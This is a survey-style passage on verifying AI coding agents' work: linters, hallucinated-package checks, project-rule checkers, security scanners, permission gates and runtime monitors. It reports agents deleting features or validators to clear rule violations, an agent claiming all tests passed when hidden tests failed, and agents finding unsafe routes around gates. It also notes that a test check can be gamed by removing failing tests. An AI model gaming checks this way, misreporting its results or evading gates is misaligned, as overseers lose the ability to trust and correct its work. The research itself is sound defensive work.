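Mothukuri and Parizi also ran their detector on 43 real repositories written largely by AI, and it reported 1,152 findings in 35 of them. In one web application, the code used four settings that no configuration file in the repository declared, including a secret key for a database service. Mothukuri and Parizi treat these as failures that would appear when the application runs. But developers usually keep secret keys out of the repository and define them on the server, so the detector can't tell whether an undeclared key was forgotten or is defined there.

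*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this kind of check goes wrong. Liu built a linter for the configuration files of AI agents, which specify settings such as an agent's model, instructions and tools. It reported at least one error in 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub. Liu then checked a random sample of 50 errors against the projects they came from, excluding CrewAI, a framework that normally defines tools in code. The field reported as missing was in fact missing in 27 cases, while Python code or an environment variable supplied it in the other 23. The linter's precision was therefore 54%, with a confidence interval of about 40% to 67%. Precision was lowest for missing instructions, where 11 of 28 alarms were correct.

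Liu then extended the linter to read the Python code as well. It dismissed 22 of the 23 false alarms and kept all 27 real errors, which raised precision to 96%. In a larger sample of 175, the extended linter dismissed all 85 false alarms but also one real error.

Before this, Liu had tested the linter in the usual way, by planting faults in ten working configurations. It found all 42 faults and raised no alarms on the originals. A team that ran only this test would have expected nearly perfect results on real projects. The rules worked when the configuration file was complete, as it was in the test, but in real projects the file often held only half of the configuration. A program that read the other half was enough to correct this, without an expert.

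### Invented package names

Agents sometimes add a package that doesn't exist. A program can look the name up in the public registry, as Sharma and colleagues' system does, and block the package if it isn't listed. Unlike a check against Python's grammar, though, this one relies on a standard that strangers can change.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent packages. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions without tools to look anything up. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. All five invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for registering such names to catch people who install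 them, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Anyone with an email address can register an invented name, and the lookup then accepts it. When Churilov looked up the 2,282 invented names again about six months later, somebody had registered 25 of them. A lookup at that point would still have rejected the other 2,257, or 98.9%. But the check matters most for the registered names it misses, because installing a package that doesn't exist only produces an error. At least one of the 25 had carried malware and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

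One response is to examine the package as well as its name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a classifier that relies mainly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub page. Their system flagged 179 names from a small Llama model and its larger backup. Half of these already existed in Python's registry, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Raj and Sahu didn't show that any were malicious.

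Many of the flagged names may not have been mistakes. In Python, the name that code uses to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a program correctly says `import skimage` after `scikit-image` is installed. By a count from Raj and Sahu's table, at least 54 of the 90 flags on existing names were for `pil`, `faiss`, `skimage` and others that correct programs import in this way. Such a flag was a false alarm if the agent wrote the name in an import statement, but correct if the agent told the developer to install a package of that name. Churilov had run into the same problem in an earlier list of names that all five models had supposedly invented, where 26 of the names came only from correct import statements.

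A list that maps import names to package names removes many of these false alarms. Catching the misses requires a standard that outsiders can't edit, such as a list of packages the team has approved. The check is then an exact comparison again, and it rejects an attacker's package even if its registry page looks convincing. It also rejects every useful new package until somebody on the team approves it.

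## Project rules turned into checks on code

A list of approved packages is one example of a project rule, a convention that holds in one project but may be wrong in another. The Python web framework Django requires an issue number in each commit message, but Flask, another Python web framework, forbids one. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* found that only 12 of 823 rules from twelve open-source projects resembled a rule in another of the projects. General-purpose tools therefore can't include most of these rules in advance, so somebody has to turn each project's written guidelines into checks.

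### From a sentence to a check

Suppose the shop's guidelines tell developers to add a test whenever they add a function to the pricing code. A program can check this in two steps. The precondition selects the things the rule applies to, in this case every function that the change adds to the pricing code. The post-condition then looks at each of them and decides whether a test in the same change calls it. There are four possible outcomes:

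| The agent's change | What the precondition selects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `basket_price` and a test that calls it | `basket_price` | Satisfied |
| Adds `basket_price` without a test | `basket_price` | Violated |
| Corrects a spelling mistake on the home page | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Adds pricing code with unbalanced brackets | Unknown, because the program can't read the file | Undetermined |

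Counting "not applicable" as a pass can greatly overstate how often agents follow a project's rules. In one setting of SWE-CC, the benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, only about 24% of a project's rules applied to the average run, and agents satisfied 56% of the applicable rules that the checks could decide. Counting all the other rules as passes would have raised that rate to about 90%.

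Leaving these cases out creates a smaller problem, because an agent can then improve its score by doing less. In an example from the benchmark, a one-line change without a description triggers six rules and satisfies them all, for a score of 100%. A fuller submission with a description and release notes triggers 24 and satisfies 23, or 96%. SWE-CC therefore reports two ratios:

- triggering rate = rules that applied ÷ all the project's rules
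- compliance rate = rules satisfied ÷ rules that applied and could be decided

The precondition has to select every situation where the rule applies, not only those where the agent broke it. For example, a rule may forbid force-pushing, which means overwriting a project's shared history. The precondition should then select every push, and the post-condition should test whether the push used the force option. If the precondition selected only forced pushes, the check would still find violations, but it could never record that an agent had pushed correctly.

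### Which rules a program can decide

To build SWE-CC, Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of the twelve projects and split it into 1,759 individual rules. Of these, 770 were excluded. Some concerned things absent from the test setting, such as a discussion with a reviewer. Others duplicated another rule or depended on outside facts, such as whether a change was the contributor's first.

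The remaining reason was that a rule was subjective. The benchmark's test for this is to write down what would count as breaking the rule. If the description needs a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate", the documentation doesn't contain a standard that a program could check the code against. An instruction to keep the code minimal would fail this test.

That left 989 rules. The model wrote a checker for each of the 823 mandatory ones and none for the 166 advisory ones, since breaking a recommendation isn't a fault. Telling the two apart requires reading the text around a rule as well as looking for the word "must". The mathematics library SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, and Django limits it to 72. SWE-CC treats SymPy's limit as mandatory and Django's as advisory, because the text around Django's rule permits exceptions.

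Only 294 of the 823 checks test their rule exactly, for example by counting characters. The other 529 are approximate and look for a visible sign that the rule was followed. Django requires commit messages in the past tense, so the check accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. This agreed with a human reading on 99.6% of 3,661 messages. Other signs are weaker evidence. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, requires functions marked as obsolete to appear in a reference list. The check confirms that the agent edited the list, but not that it added the right name.

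Each checker came with example cases, usually one that satisfies the rule, one that violates it and one where it doesn't apply. These cases catch programming errors but not a misreading of the rule, because the model that wrote the checker also wrote them. Two software engineers therefore audited a sample of 150 checkers against the original text of the rules. They accepted 87.2%, adjusted for the size of each project.

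At that rate, about one checker in eight doesn't correctly encode its rule. The most common problem was a precondition that matched cases the rule didn't cover. In a benchmark, such errors add some noise to the scores. If the same checkers blocked changes in a harness, they would force an agent to alter correct code. The auditors didn't maintain any of these projects, and a maintainer might know exceptions that the documentation leaves out.

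### Working code that breaks the rules

SWE-CC gave 500 bug-fixing tasks to four models, each in two harnesses. The agents had to produce a complete contribution with tests, a commit and a description, and their prompt included an instruction to read the project's guidelines online before starting. Depending on the model and harness, 75–94% of the fixes worked, but the agents complied with only 52–64% of the applicable rules. Runs with a working fix broke 7.7 rules on average. Half of these violations were in the steps the agent took, such as committing without running the tests, rather than in the finished code.

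One cause was that the agents rarely saw the guidelines. They tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs, and got any text of the rules in 12.6%. When the researchers put all the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it, the agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by about nine percentage points, to roughly 66%. The share of working fixes hardly changed.

So agents that were given the rules still broke about a third of those that applied. The file helped a lot with commit message conventions, raising compliance in the OpenHands harness from 63% to 90%. It helped much less with rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which tools were used, where compliance rose from 21% to 31%. An agent can't satisfy some of these rules on its own. Eighteen of the checks, most of them from this group, concern a person's involvement, such as certifying that somebody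 has read and understood the change.

The alternative to relying on the model to remember a rule is to run the check while the agent works and return the result. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that does this with the instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, that many projects now keep for coding agents. A language model first rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense on its own. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests, so that the check doesn't demand the same tool everywhere else. The system then sorts the rules by what a program would need to examine. These examples come from the instruction file of Microsoft's code editor VS Code:

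| Instruction | What the check examines | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Never run `npm run compile` | The command, before it runs | The harness blocks it |
| Don't put brackets around a function's only parameter unless they are needed | The grammatical structure of the code | The agent gets the line and a suggested correction |
| Put new files only in certain subfolders of `workbench` | The file's path | The agent gets the path and a better location |
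| Don't use another component's storage keys just to change that component | The code, as judged by a language model | The agent gets a warning |

The last rule needs a judge because the text of a key doesn't reliably show which component it belongs to or why the code uses it. Sharma treats a judge's verdicts as warnings rather than blocks because the judge may be wrong.

On 300 bug-fixing tasks, agents complied with 67.0% of the constraints when they had only the instructions and 88.3% when ContextCov ran its checks, which cut violations by nearly two thirds. When a language model reflected on the work instead, compliance was 50.3% and the feedback cost 3.4 times as much. According to Sharma, the checks didn't reduce the share of correct fixes. They address only clear instructions that the agent disregards, not ambiguous ones.

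### Forbidden things and missing things

Prohibitions are the easiest project rules to automate, because a program can search for the forbidden thing. But most of the violations in *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) were omissions. *Harness-IF* tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of requests and 25–35 rules. Of the 8,440 failures, 77.1% concerned rules that require an action or set a minimum, 20.8% concerned rules that forbid something or set a maximum, and the rest concerned preferences.

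Agents failed to do what a rule demands only slightly more often than they did what a rule forbids (23.8% against 20.8%). Demands accounted for most failures mainly because agents had over three times as many chances to break one (27,306 against 8,443). In a project with mostly prohibitions, most failures could come from prohibitions instead.

For this set of rules, a perfect detector of forbidden content would still have missed about four fifths of the failures. Omissions are also harder to detect with a program. A search for `print(` can find forbidden console output whatever the purpose of the change. To find a missing test, the program must first establish that a test was due, which requires it to identify a new pricing function. Checks for omissions therefore depend on the precondition much more than checks for forbidden content do. If the precondition fails to select the new function,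 the check returns "not applicable" and the missing test goes unreported.

Huang and colleagues also tried to distinguish models that followed a rule from those that would have done the same thing without it. They ran tasks without a given rule to see what models do by default, and supplemented these results with human labels. For all 12 models, compliance with rules that went against the default was 3.6–7.4 points below their overall average. A team with time to write only a few checks should probably start with its unusual conventions, because an agent may follow an ordinary one without reading it.

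These percentages are less reliable than the number of verdicts suggests, because 86.8% of the verdicts involved a language model. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of a different judge on 116 cases, and the two agreed on only 62.1%. The gap between default and unusual rules also appeared in the verdicts that programs made alone, where it averaged 13 points. The split between omissions and prohibitions has no such confirmation.

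### Repairing the code or deleting it

Finding a violation is useful only if the agent fixes it properly. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on raw threads in the storage code or a requirement to supply a test with each new command. Another five changes contained no defects.

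Nine free analysis tools, run with standard settings, together found 8 of the 31 planted defects. CodeAssure, a commercial checker given each project's rules, found at least part of each of the 31. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the rules it was given included the types that the defects broke, so this result isn't surprising. The study presents it as evidence that knowing a project's rules is valuable, not as proof that CodeAssure is a better analyser. Several of the free tools also accept custom rules.

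Six of the eight defects turned up in the ordinary build of Rust projects. Some of the forbidden dependencies made two packages depend on each other, which stops the build. In other cases, the project's settings already contained the rule, such as a ban on a class of risky operations. If the build settings can express a convention, a team can enforce it without buying or writing a separate checker.

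Wynter then compared three ways of working. In the first, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems by itself. In the second, it received CodeAssure's findings, each with a location and a goal for the repair. In the third, the checker also reported when the agent had removed a file that belonged to the new feature. Each model made 125 attempts under each condition, and an attempt counted as a repair only if the code compiled and kept its feature:

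| Model | Agent alone | With findings | With findings and a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 repaired, 13 features removed | 67 repaired, 19 removed | 86 repaired, 7 removed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57 repaired, 31 removed | 87 repaired, 29 removed | 113 repaired, 2 removed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56 repaired, 44 removed | 106 repaired, 17 removed | 116 repaired, 0 removed |

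The findings helped every model, but without the deletion check Haiku and Sonnet kept removing features about as often as before, or more often. Removing a feature is an easy way to clear a violation because a rule applies only to code that meets its precondition. If a new command lacks its required test, the agent can write the test or delete the command. Deleting the command changes the rule's outcome from "violated" to "not applicable". A harness that checks only for remaining violations will accept either change.

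The deletion check has the same kind of weakness because it detects only removed or emptied files. In 21 of the 202 supposed Python repairs that Wynter examined across the experiments, the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour that the change was meant to add. In one project, the agent removed a validator (code that rejects bad input) that depended on code its part of the program wasn't allowed to use. This satisfied the rule, but the program then accepted input it should have rejected.

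Findings can also narrow what an agent looks for. In one change, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five attempts, Haiku fixed only that call. Without findings, it had fixed all four calls every time. The larger models avoided the problem by giving the argument a default value, which fixed every call at once. Wynter suggests telling agents to look for related problems beyond the reported ones.

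But an open-ended request for review can also lead agents to change code that has no defect. On the five changes without a defect, agents working alone edited the code or removed the feature in 66 of 75 attempts. Agents that received an empty list of findings changed nothing in any attempt. The two groups had different instructions, so the empty list may not fully explain the difference. Even so, it makes sense to have the agent fix the reported violations and to treat a wider search as a separate task.

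The size of the improvement may not carry over to other projects. Wynter's team wrote the defects and the scoring program as well as the checker. Real projects also rarely have a complete set of written rules, and a checker can't report violations of a rule that nobody has configured.

### Security scanners and who may see what

Security scanners apply the same idea to faults that attackers can exploit. Their makers supply thousands of rules meant to hold in any project. Semgrep, for instance, compares code with templates of risky patterns, while CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it.

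Path traversal is a typical target. Suppose the shop's website lets customers download invoices by file name. If the program just adds the name to the path of the invoice folder, an attacker can request `../../passwords.txt` and reach a file outside the folder. A scanner can search for code that puts a user's file name into a path without a nearby check that the result stays within the folder. This works without any knowledge of invoices, because a customer should never be able to reach files outside the folder.

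How much such rules catch depends on how closely they fit the software. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Semgrep's standard rules detected 21.7% of the 217 most recent flaws, CodeQL's detected 13.8%, and the two together detected 31.3%. These flaws are in the software that runs an agent, not in code that a coding agent wrote. The standard rules mainly target ordinary web applications, so they might do better on an online shop, but the experiment didn't test that.

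The researchers then wrote rules for the operations that agent software performs, using only the 229 older flaws as examples. Detection of the newer flaws rose to 66.8% with Semgrep and 75.1% with CodeQL. The improvement was clearest for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Standard Semgrep found none of the 15 flaws in which a program follows a link to a file it shouldn't touch, while the new rules found 13.

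These detection rates are generous because they count any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the alarm concerned something else. The new rules also raised many false alarms. On the current version of OpenClaw, they produced more than 3,000 findings with each tool, and only 6 of the 50 that Zhang and colleagues inspected (12%) were correct. The inspected findings were spread across the different rules, and the rules with the most findings had no correct ones in the sample, so the precision over all findings may be even lower.

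The largest group of flaws, 77 of the 446, consisted of ways to bypass authorisation, the part of a program that decides what each user may do. Here a scanner can detect that a check is absent. The new CodeQL rules flagged 80.5% of these cases, partly by looking for functions that carry out a sensitive operation without calling anything that resembles a permission check. It is much harder to detect that the program makes the wrong check. Suppose the coding agent writes this function for the shop:

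```python
@login_required
def show_order(order_id):
    return Order.get(order_id)
```

The first line ensures that the user is logged in, so a rule that looks for a missing login check finds nothing wrong. But any customer can change the number in the request and read another customer's order. If we replace `Order` with `Product`, the code has the same structure but is harmless, because every customer may look at every product. The original code would also be fine in a tool that only warehouse staff can log in to.

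Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that when a flaw depends on who owns a resource, the faulty code looks just like correct code unless somebody states the intended policy. Incomplete blocklists are similarly hard to detect, because a list of forbidden addresses with one entry missing is still well formed. Even with the new rules, the two scanners flagged only 37.5% and 50% of these flaws.

Someone at the shop therefore has to decide who may see what. Customers may see their own orders and warehouse staff may see all of them, but perhaps a courier should get the address without the contents of the parcel. A developer can put this policy into a function called `may_view_order` and add a project rule whose precondition selects every function that returns an order and whose post-condition requires a call to `may_view_order` first. A program can then reject the agent's version of `show_order`,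 but it can't check whether `may_view_order` itself is right. Somebody has to run that function for a customer, a courier and a warehouse worker, and compare the results with the policy.

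## Gates and monitors on the agent's actions

Some project rules, such as "never touch the production database", concern the agent's actions rather than its code. Many teams put these rules in the agent's instruction file, but the model may not follow them. A gate instead runs between the model's request and the action, and blocks the action until a condition is met.

The same rule can exist in either form, and nothing in the instruction file shows a developer which sentences have a gate behind them.

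### Written rules without a control behind them

Claude Code has some built-in gates. Permission rules can allow or deny particular commands, file paths and web domains, or require a person's approval. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, estimated how many of the security rules that developers write could be enforced by one of these controls.

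Yan collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, the instruction files that Claude Code reads, and searched them for words such as "must", "never" and "ask before". The search found 4,661 lines or sentences. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged whether a built-in control matched each one. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers. A control counted as a match only if it covered the same action, target, condition and approver as the written rule and did not also block many safe actions.

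Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. The estimate on the strictest standard was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by denying that exact command. No built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because these controls compare commands and paths but can't check a commit's contents.

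Automation could still enforce some of the other 84–96%. Yan left out hooks because a developer has to write code for them or rely on a model's judgement. A hook that runs a secret scanner before every commit would enforce the second rule fairly well. The 4–16% figure measures how often a developer can get enforcement without programming, and someone still has to find the control in the documentation and turn it on.

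The estimate also covers only the rules that the search found. A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found that the search had caught 66.3% of their security rules. The files came from the top results of a GitHub search, so they aren't a random sample of projects.

### One rules file and four agents

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure how well written rules restrain coding agents that could break them. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small web projects. Each run had a 278-word rules file, a neutral text of the same length, or neither. Dhuri turned off the prompts that ask a person for permission and placed a gate in front of a simulated service to block and log forbidden requests.

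Agents attempted something forbidden in five of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked every attempt. With so few attempts we can't tell whether the file made a difference, and Dhuri draws no conclusion at any of the boundaries. Because of a mistake in the experiment's script, these two groups never faced the simulated service without the gate. The runs with the neutral text did, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45.

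The file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. Across the four agents, the share of hidden tests that passed fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it. Almost all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file included rules to add idempotency keys (codes that let a server recognise a repeated request), which the tasks didn't ask for, and to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, while the other three agents kept to the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

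The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the two conflicting instructions, and the 11 steps come from only four projects, so the results don't show how often an agent would make this choice. Still, a conflict like this can go unnoticed in prose. A developer who turned both instructions into checks would probably have found it quickly, because no change could pass both on these tasks.

### When blocking an action improves the result

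Gates can help an agent finish its task correctly, though they are usually thought of as a safety measure with drawbacks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this in a simulated airline's customer service, not in programming. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, but the cancellation tool checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, so a forbidden cancellation produces no error. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures left the data wrong without any error from a tool.

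Reddy and colleagues added gates of this form:

gate(tool, arguments, current data) → allow or reject

Before a cancellation, for example, the gate reads the reservation and checks the fare, timing, insurance and any flights already taken against the policy. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the tool doesn't run and the agent gets the reason. The check is exact and involves no language model.

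Four such gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave 30.8% and 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

Of the four gates, the one on cancellations was right in all 161 of its rejections and accounted for nearly the whole gain, while another was right in only 5% of its rejections. A team that looked only at the combined result would have kept both, so each gate needs to be measured separately. Each gate was also set to let a call through if its own program crashed, which avoids false alarms but can miss bad calls. For an action such as deleting a database, most teams would want a crashed gate to block the call.

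The result probably extends to stronger models, though there is less evidence for this. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in one experiment with five runs per task. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already blocked forbidden operations. For a coding agent, the best place for a gate is therefore in front of a tool that accepts any well-formed request, such as a deployment command that publishes a version whether or not it has passed its tests.

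A study of similar customer-service tasks had less encouraging results. The checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), who included the study in their review of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, point out that this finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

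The two results may differ because the agents have different work left to do after a rejection. Once an agent learns that a ticket isn't refundable, it only has to tell the customer. But an agent that still has to finish a task needs a permitted way to do it, so a rejection message such as "run the full test suite, then push" is likely to work better than "denied".

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

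The airline gates needed only the current data, but many rules depend on what the agent did earlier. A run monitor tracks the sequence of actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before it happens and can intervene only by stopping the program.

The answer is that it can enforce only safety properties. The term is technical and needn't involve any danger. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. Write P for the set of acceptable runs and s[..i] for the first i steps of a run s. Then P is a safety property if

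s ∉ P ⇒ for some i, no continuation t puts s[..i]t in P

A monitor can act only on the steps so far, so it needs every unacceptable run to reach a point after which it can no longer turn out well. If an unacceptable run could still turn out well at every step, stopping it might interrupt an acceptable run, and never stopping it would allow the violation.

"No push before the tests pass" is a safety property. (To push is to send changes to the team's shared copy of the project.) The moment an agent pushes untested code, the rule is broken, and running the tests afterwards can't undo that. A monitor with two states can enforce it, starting in "untested":

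| Current state | Agent edits a file | Full test run passes | Full test run fails | Agent tries to push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Untested | Tested | Untested | Blocked |
| Tested | Untested | Tested | Untested | Allowed |

If the agent edits a file, passes the tests and pushes, the monitor allows the push. If the agent then edits another file and tries to push again without rerunning the tests, the monitor blocks the push because the edit returned the state to "untested". If the developer forgot to include that transition, the monitor would still work as written, but it would enforce a weaker rule that allows every later push after one successful test run.

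Defining the actions in the column headings is harder than filling in the rest of the table. Schneider discusses a similar monitor that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It works only if the developer's definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message, and some of these may be hard to find. Likewise, a check for the text `git push` will miss a script that pushes as its last step. Every push ends at the server that holds the shared copy, so the gate is more dependable there.

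The check "full test run passes" needs the same care, because an agent could run one test out of 500 or remove the one that fails. It's safer for the monitor to run a fixed test command itself and store the result where the agent can't change it. Schneider requires this kind of isolation for the whole method.

Harnesses usually reject a forbidden action and let the agent continue, instead of ending the session. According to Schneider, a monitor that can do this can't enforce any rule that it couldn't enforce by ending the session.

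A monitor enforcing the rule "tests are eventually written" never reaches a point where it should step in. Even if the agent has worked for three hours without writing a test, it could still write one in the next step. Rules like this, which any unfinished run could still satisfy, are called liveness properties.

A deadline can turn such a rule into a safety property. A monitor can enforce "within 50 steps", because a stopped agent takes no more steps, but not "within ten minutes", because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Even then, halting the agent at step 50 prevents a violation only formally, since there are still no tests. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

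A better solution is to make the requirement a condition for something the team can withhold, as in "no push until every new pricing function has a test". This rule is a safety property, so if the agent never writes the test, the team goes without the feature but doesn't get untested pricing code.

### Monitors that add or hold back actions

A harness can do more than stop an agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that change the sequence of actions on its way from the program to the outside world. Each type below can also stop the run:

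| Type of monitor | What it can do | Example in a coding harness |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only stop the run | End the session when the agent tries to push untested code |
| Suppression | Drop an action | Skip the push and let the agent continue |
| Insertion | Add an action | Run the tests when the agent tries to push |
| Edit | Drop and add actions | Hold the push, run the tests, then push if they pass |

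Ligatti and colleagues judge these monitors by two principles. Soundness means that the monitor's output always obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it. Roughly, a sound monitor has no misses and a transparent one has no false alarms. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor that blocks everything is usually sound and one that blocks nothing is transparent.

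How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly we define transparency. If the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run immediately and unchanged, and the program can take any actions in any order, then even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties. When it alters a run that looks unacceptable so far, it may be altering one that would have become acceptable.

The extra powers do help if the altered run only has to be equivalent to the original. In one of the paper's examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car may show their ticket before or after boarding. When a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor can't determine whether they will do so later, so it inserts the action of showing the ticket to the driver. Showing it again later does no harm.

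Running tests is like showing the ticket in that an extra run usually changes nothing, so a harness can guarantee that "the tests are eventually run" by running them itself. It can't guarantee in the same way that useful tests are eventually written. To insert a test for the shop's discount, the monitor would need the right price for a basket, which has to come from the ticket or from someone at the shop. Ligatti and colleagues mention a similar limit for monitors that lack a password or key needed to insert an action.

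Gates that block actions have limits too. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide immediately whether to allow an irreversible payment risks either allowing one that is never confirmed or interfering with an acceptable run. Ray proves that such gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata.

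Coding harnesses often have to decide whether to allow a command before seeing later ones, because the model reads the result of each command before choosing the next. A harness can delay a push until the end of the session, since the agent rarely needs its result, but it can't delay a database query, because the agent needs the answer to continue.

### When the condition is a matter of judgement

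The rule "No push until the change serves the ticket's purpose" has the same two-state table as the rule about tests, with one heading replaced. It is a valid safety property as long as something can signal to the monitor when that heading applies. Ray's main theorem has the same condition. A gate that receives correct answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can track, leaving aside a rule that permits nothing. The theorem does not specify where the answers come from.

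Suppose first that somebody has spelled out the purpose completely, as the right price for every possible basket. Even then, Rice's theorem rules out a program that could tell, for any given code, whether it returns those prices. The reason is easiest to see from an example:

```python
def basket_price(items):
    run(other_program)
    return correct_price(items)
```

This function returns the right prices if `other_program` finishes, and otherwise never returns. So a procedure that could always tell whether a pricing function is correct could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The same construction works for other behaviour if `correct_price` is replaced by code with that behaviour.

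Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate the theorem for the actions a program takes while it runs, since a program can do damage without returning a result. They also study guards, which are programs that examine a model's output before anyone uses it. A perfect guard has no misses and no false alarms. If the model can produce any text, a perfect guard exists exactly when some procedure can decide whether any given output is forbidden. Otherwise, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a guard with no misses must block infinitely many harmless ones.

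The theorems still leave room for automated checks, because they concern a single procedure for all programs. We can run the shop's discount function to see whether it charges £45 for a £50 basket. More generally, Amer and colleagues note that if every program finishes within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, running the programs shows whether they do anything forbidden.

Infinitely many errors can also be harmless if they concern programs nobody will ever write. The theorem sets no minimum average error rate. For any fixed pattern of outputs, there is a guard with no misses and as few false alarms as we like, although no general method will construct it. A check can also be useful despite some false alarms. Type checkers reject some programs that would have run without trouble, and developers accept this because the rewrite is usually short.

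A monitor that checks each operation just before it runs can stop a script exactly when it tries to delete the customer database, with no misses or false alarms. No procedure can read every possible script and determine in advance whether it will ever do so. The monitor works only if it can check and block every operation, and only if the fault lies in the action itself. Writing to `pricing.py` is the same action whether the new discount is right or wrong, so the monitor doesn't make it any easier to check the file's contents.

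Restricting the language in which people write rules can also help. Ray asks whether a program can tell if a set of rules could ever block anything. This matters because a gate that can never fire looks the same as one that has found no problems. No program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules can use two counters that go both up and down and can be tested for zero. If the counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed limits, as in "at most three deployments a day", a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. Most of the quotas and spending limits that teams use are of this simpler kind.

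None of this helps when nobody has fully written down the purpose. Amer and colleagues point out that a policy becomes a definite set of forbidden outputs only when somebody specifies it. The shop's ticket doesn't mention gift cards, so even a hypothetical checker that could decide every question about a program's behaviour would approve the version that discounts gift cards.

Teams can ask a language model whether a change serves its purpose, but the gate is then subject to the model's errors. Ray had 23 judge models score 132 short instructions, 35 of which stated an attacker's goal, and then set each judge's threshold to keep the rate of missed attacks below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges, had to block 78% of the legitimate instructions. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything. The small amount of data was part of the problem.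 With only about 17 attacks to calibrate on, the method can't certify a 5% miss rate for any judge, however good. The instructions also lacked the context that a judge in a harness would have.

A gate also changes what the agent does next, so its error rates on past actions aren't enough to predict how well it will work. In another of Ray's experiments, a gate with a small judge model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But it blocked more than three quarters of the agent's actions, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Nobody could have predicted those five from logs of the agent working without a gate, so a team has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out what the gate does.

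### Runs that look healthy

Some monitors look for signs that the agent is in difficulty, such as repeatedly running a failing command, rather than enforcing a rule. These can be useful, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may show no such signs. To produce the faulty version of the discount that applies to each item, an agent would read the ticket, open the pricing file, edit it, run some tests and finish, which are the same steps it would take to produce the correct version.

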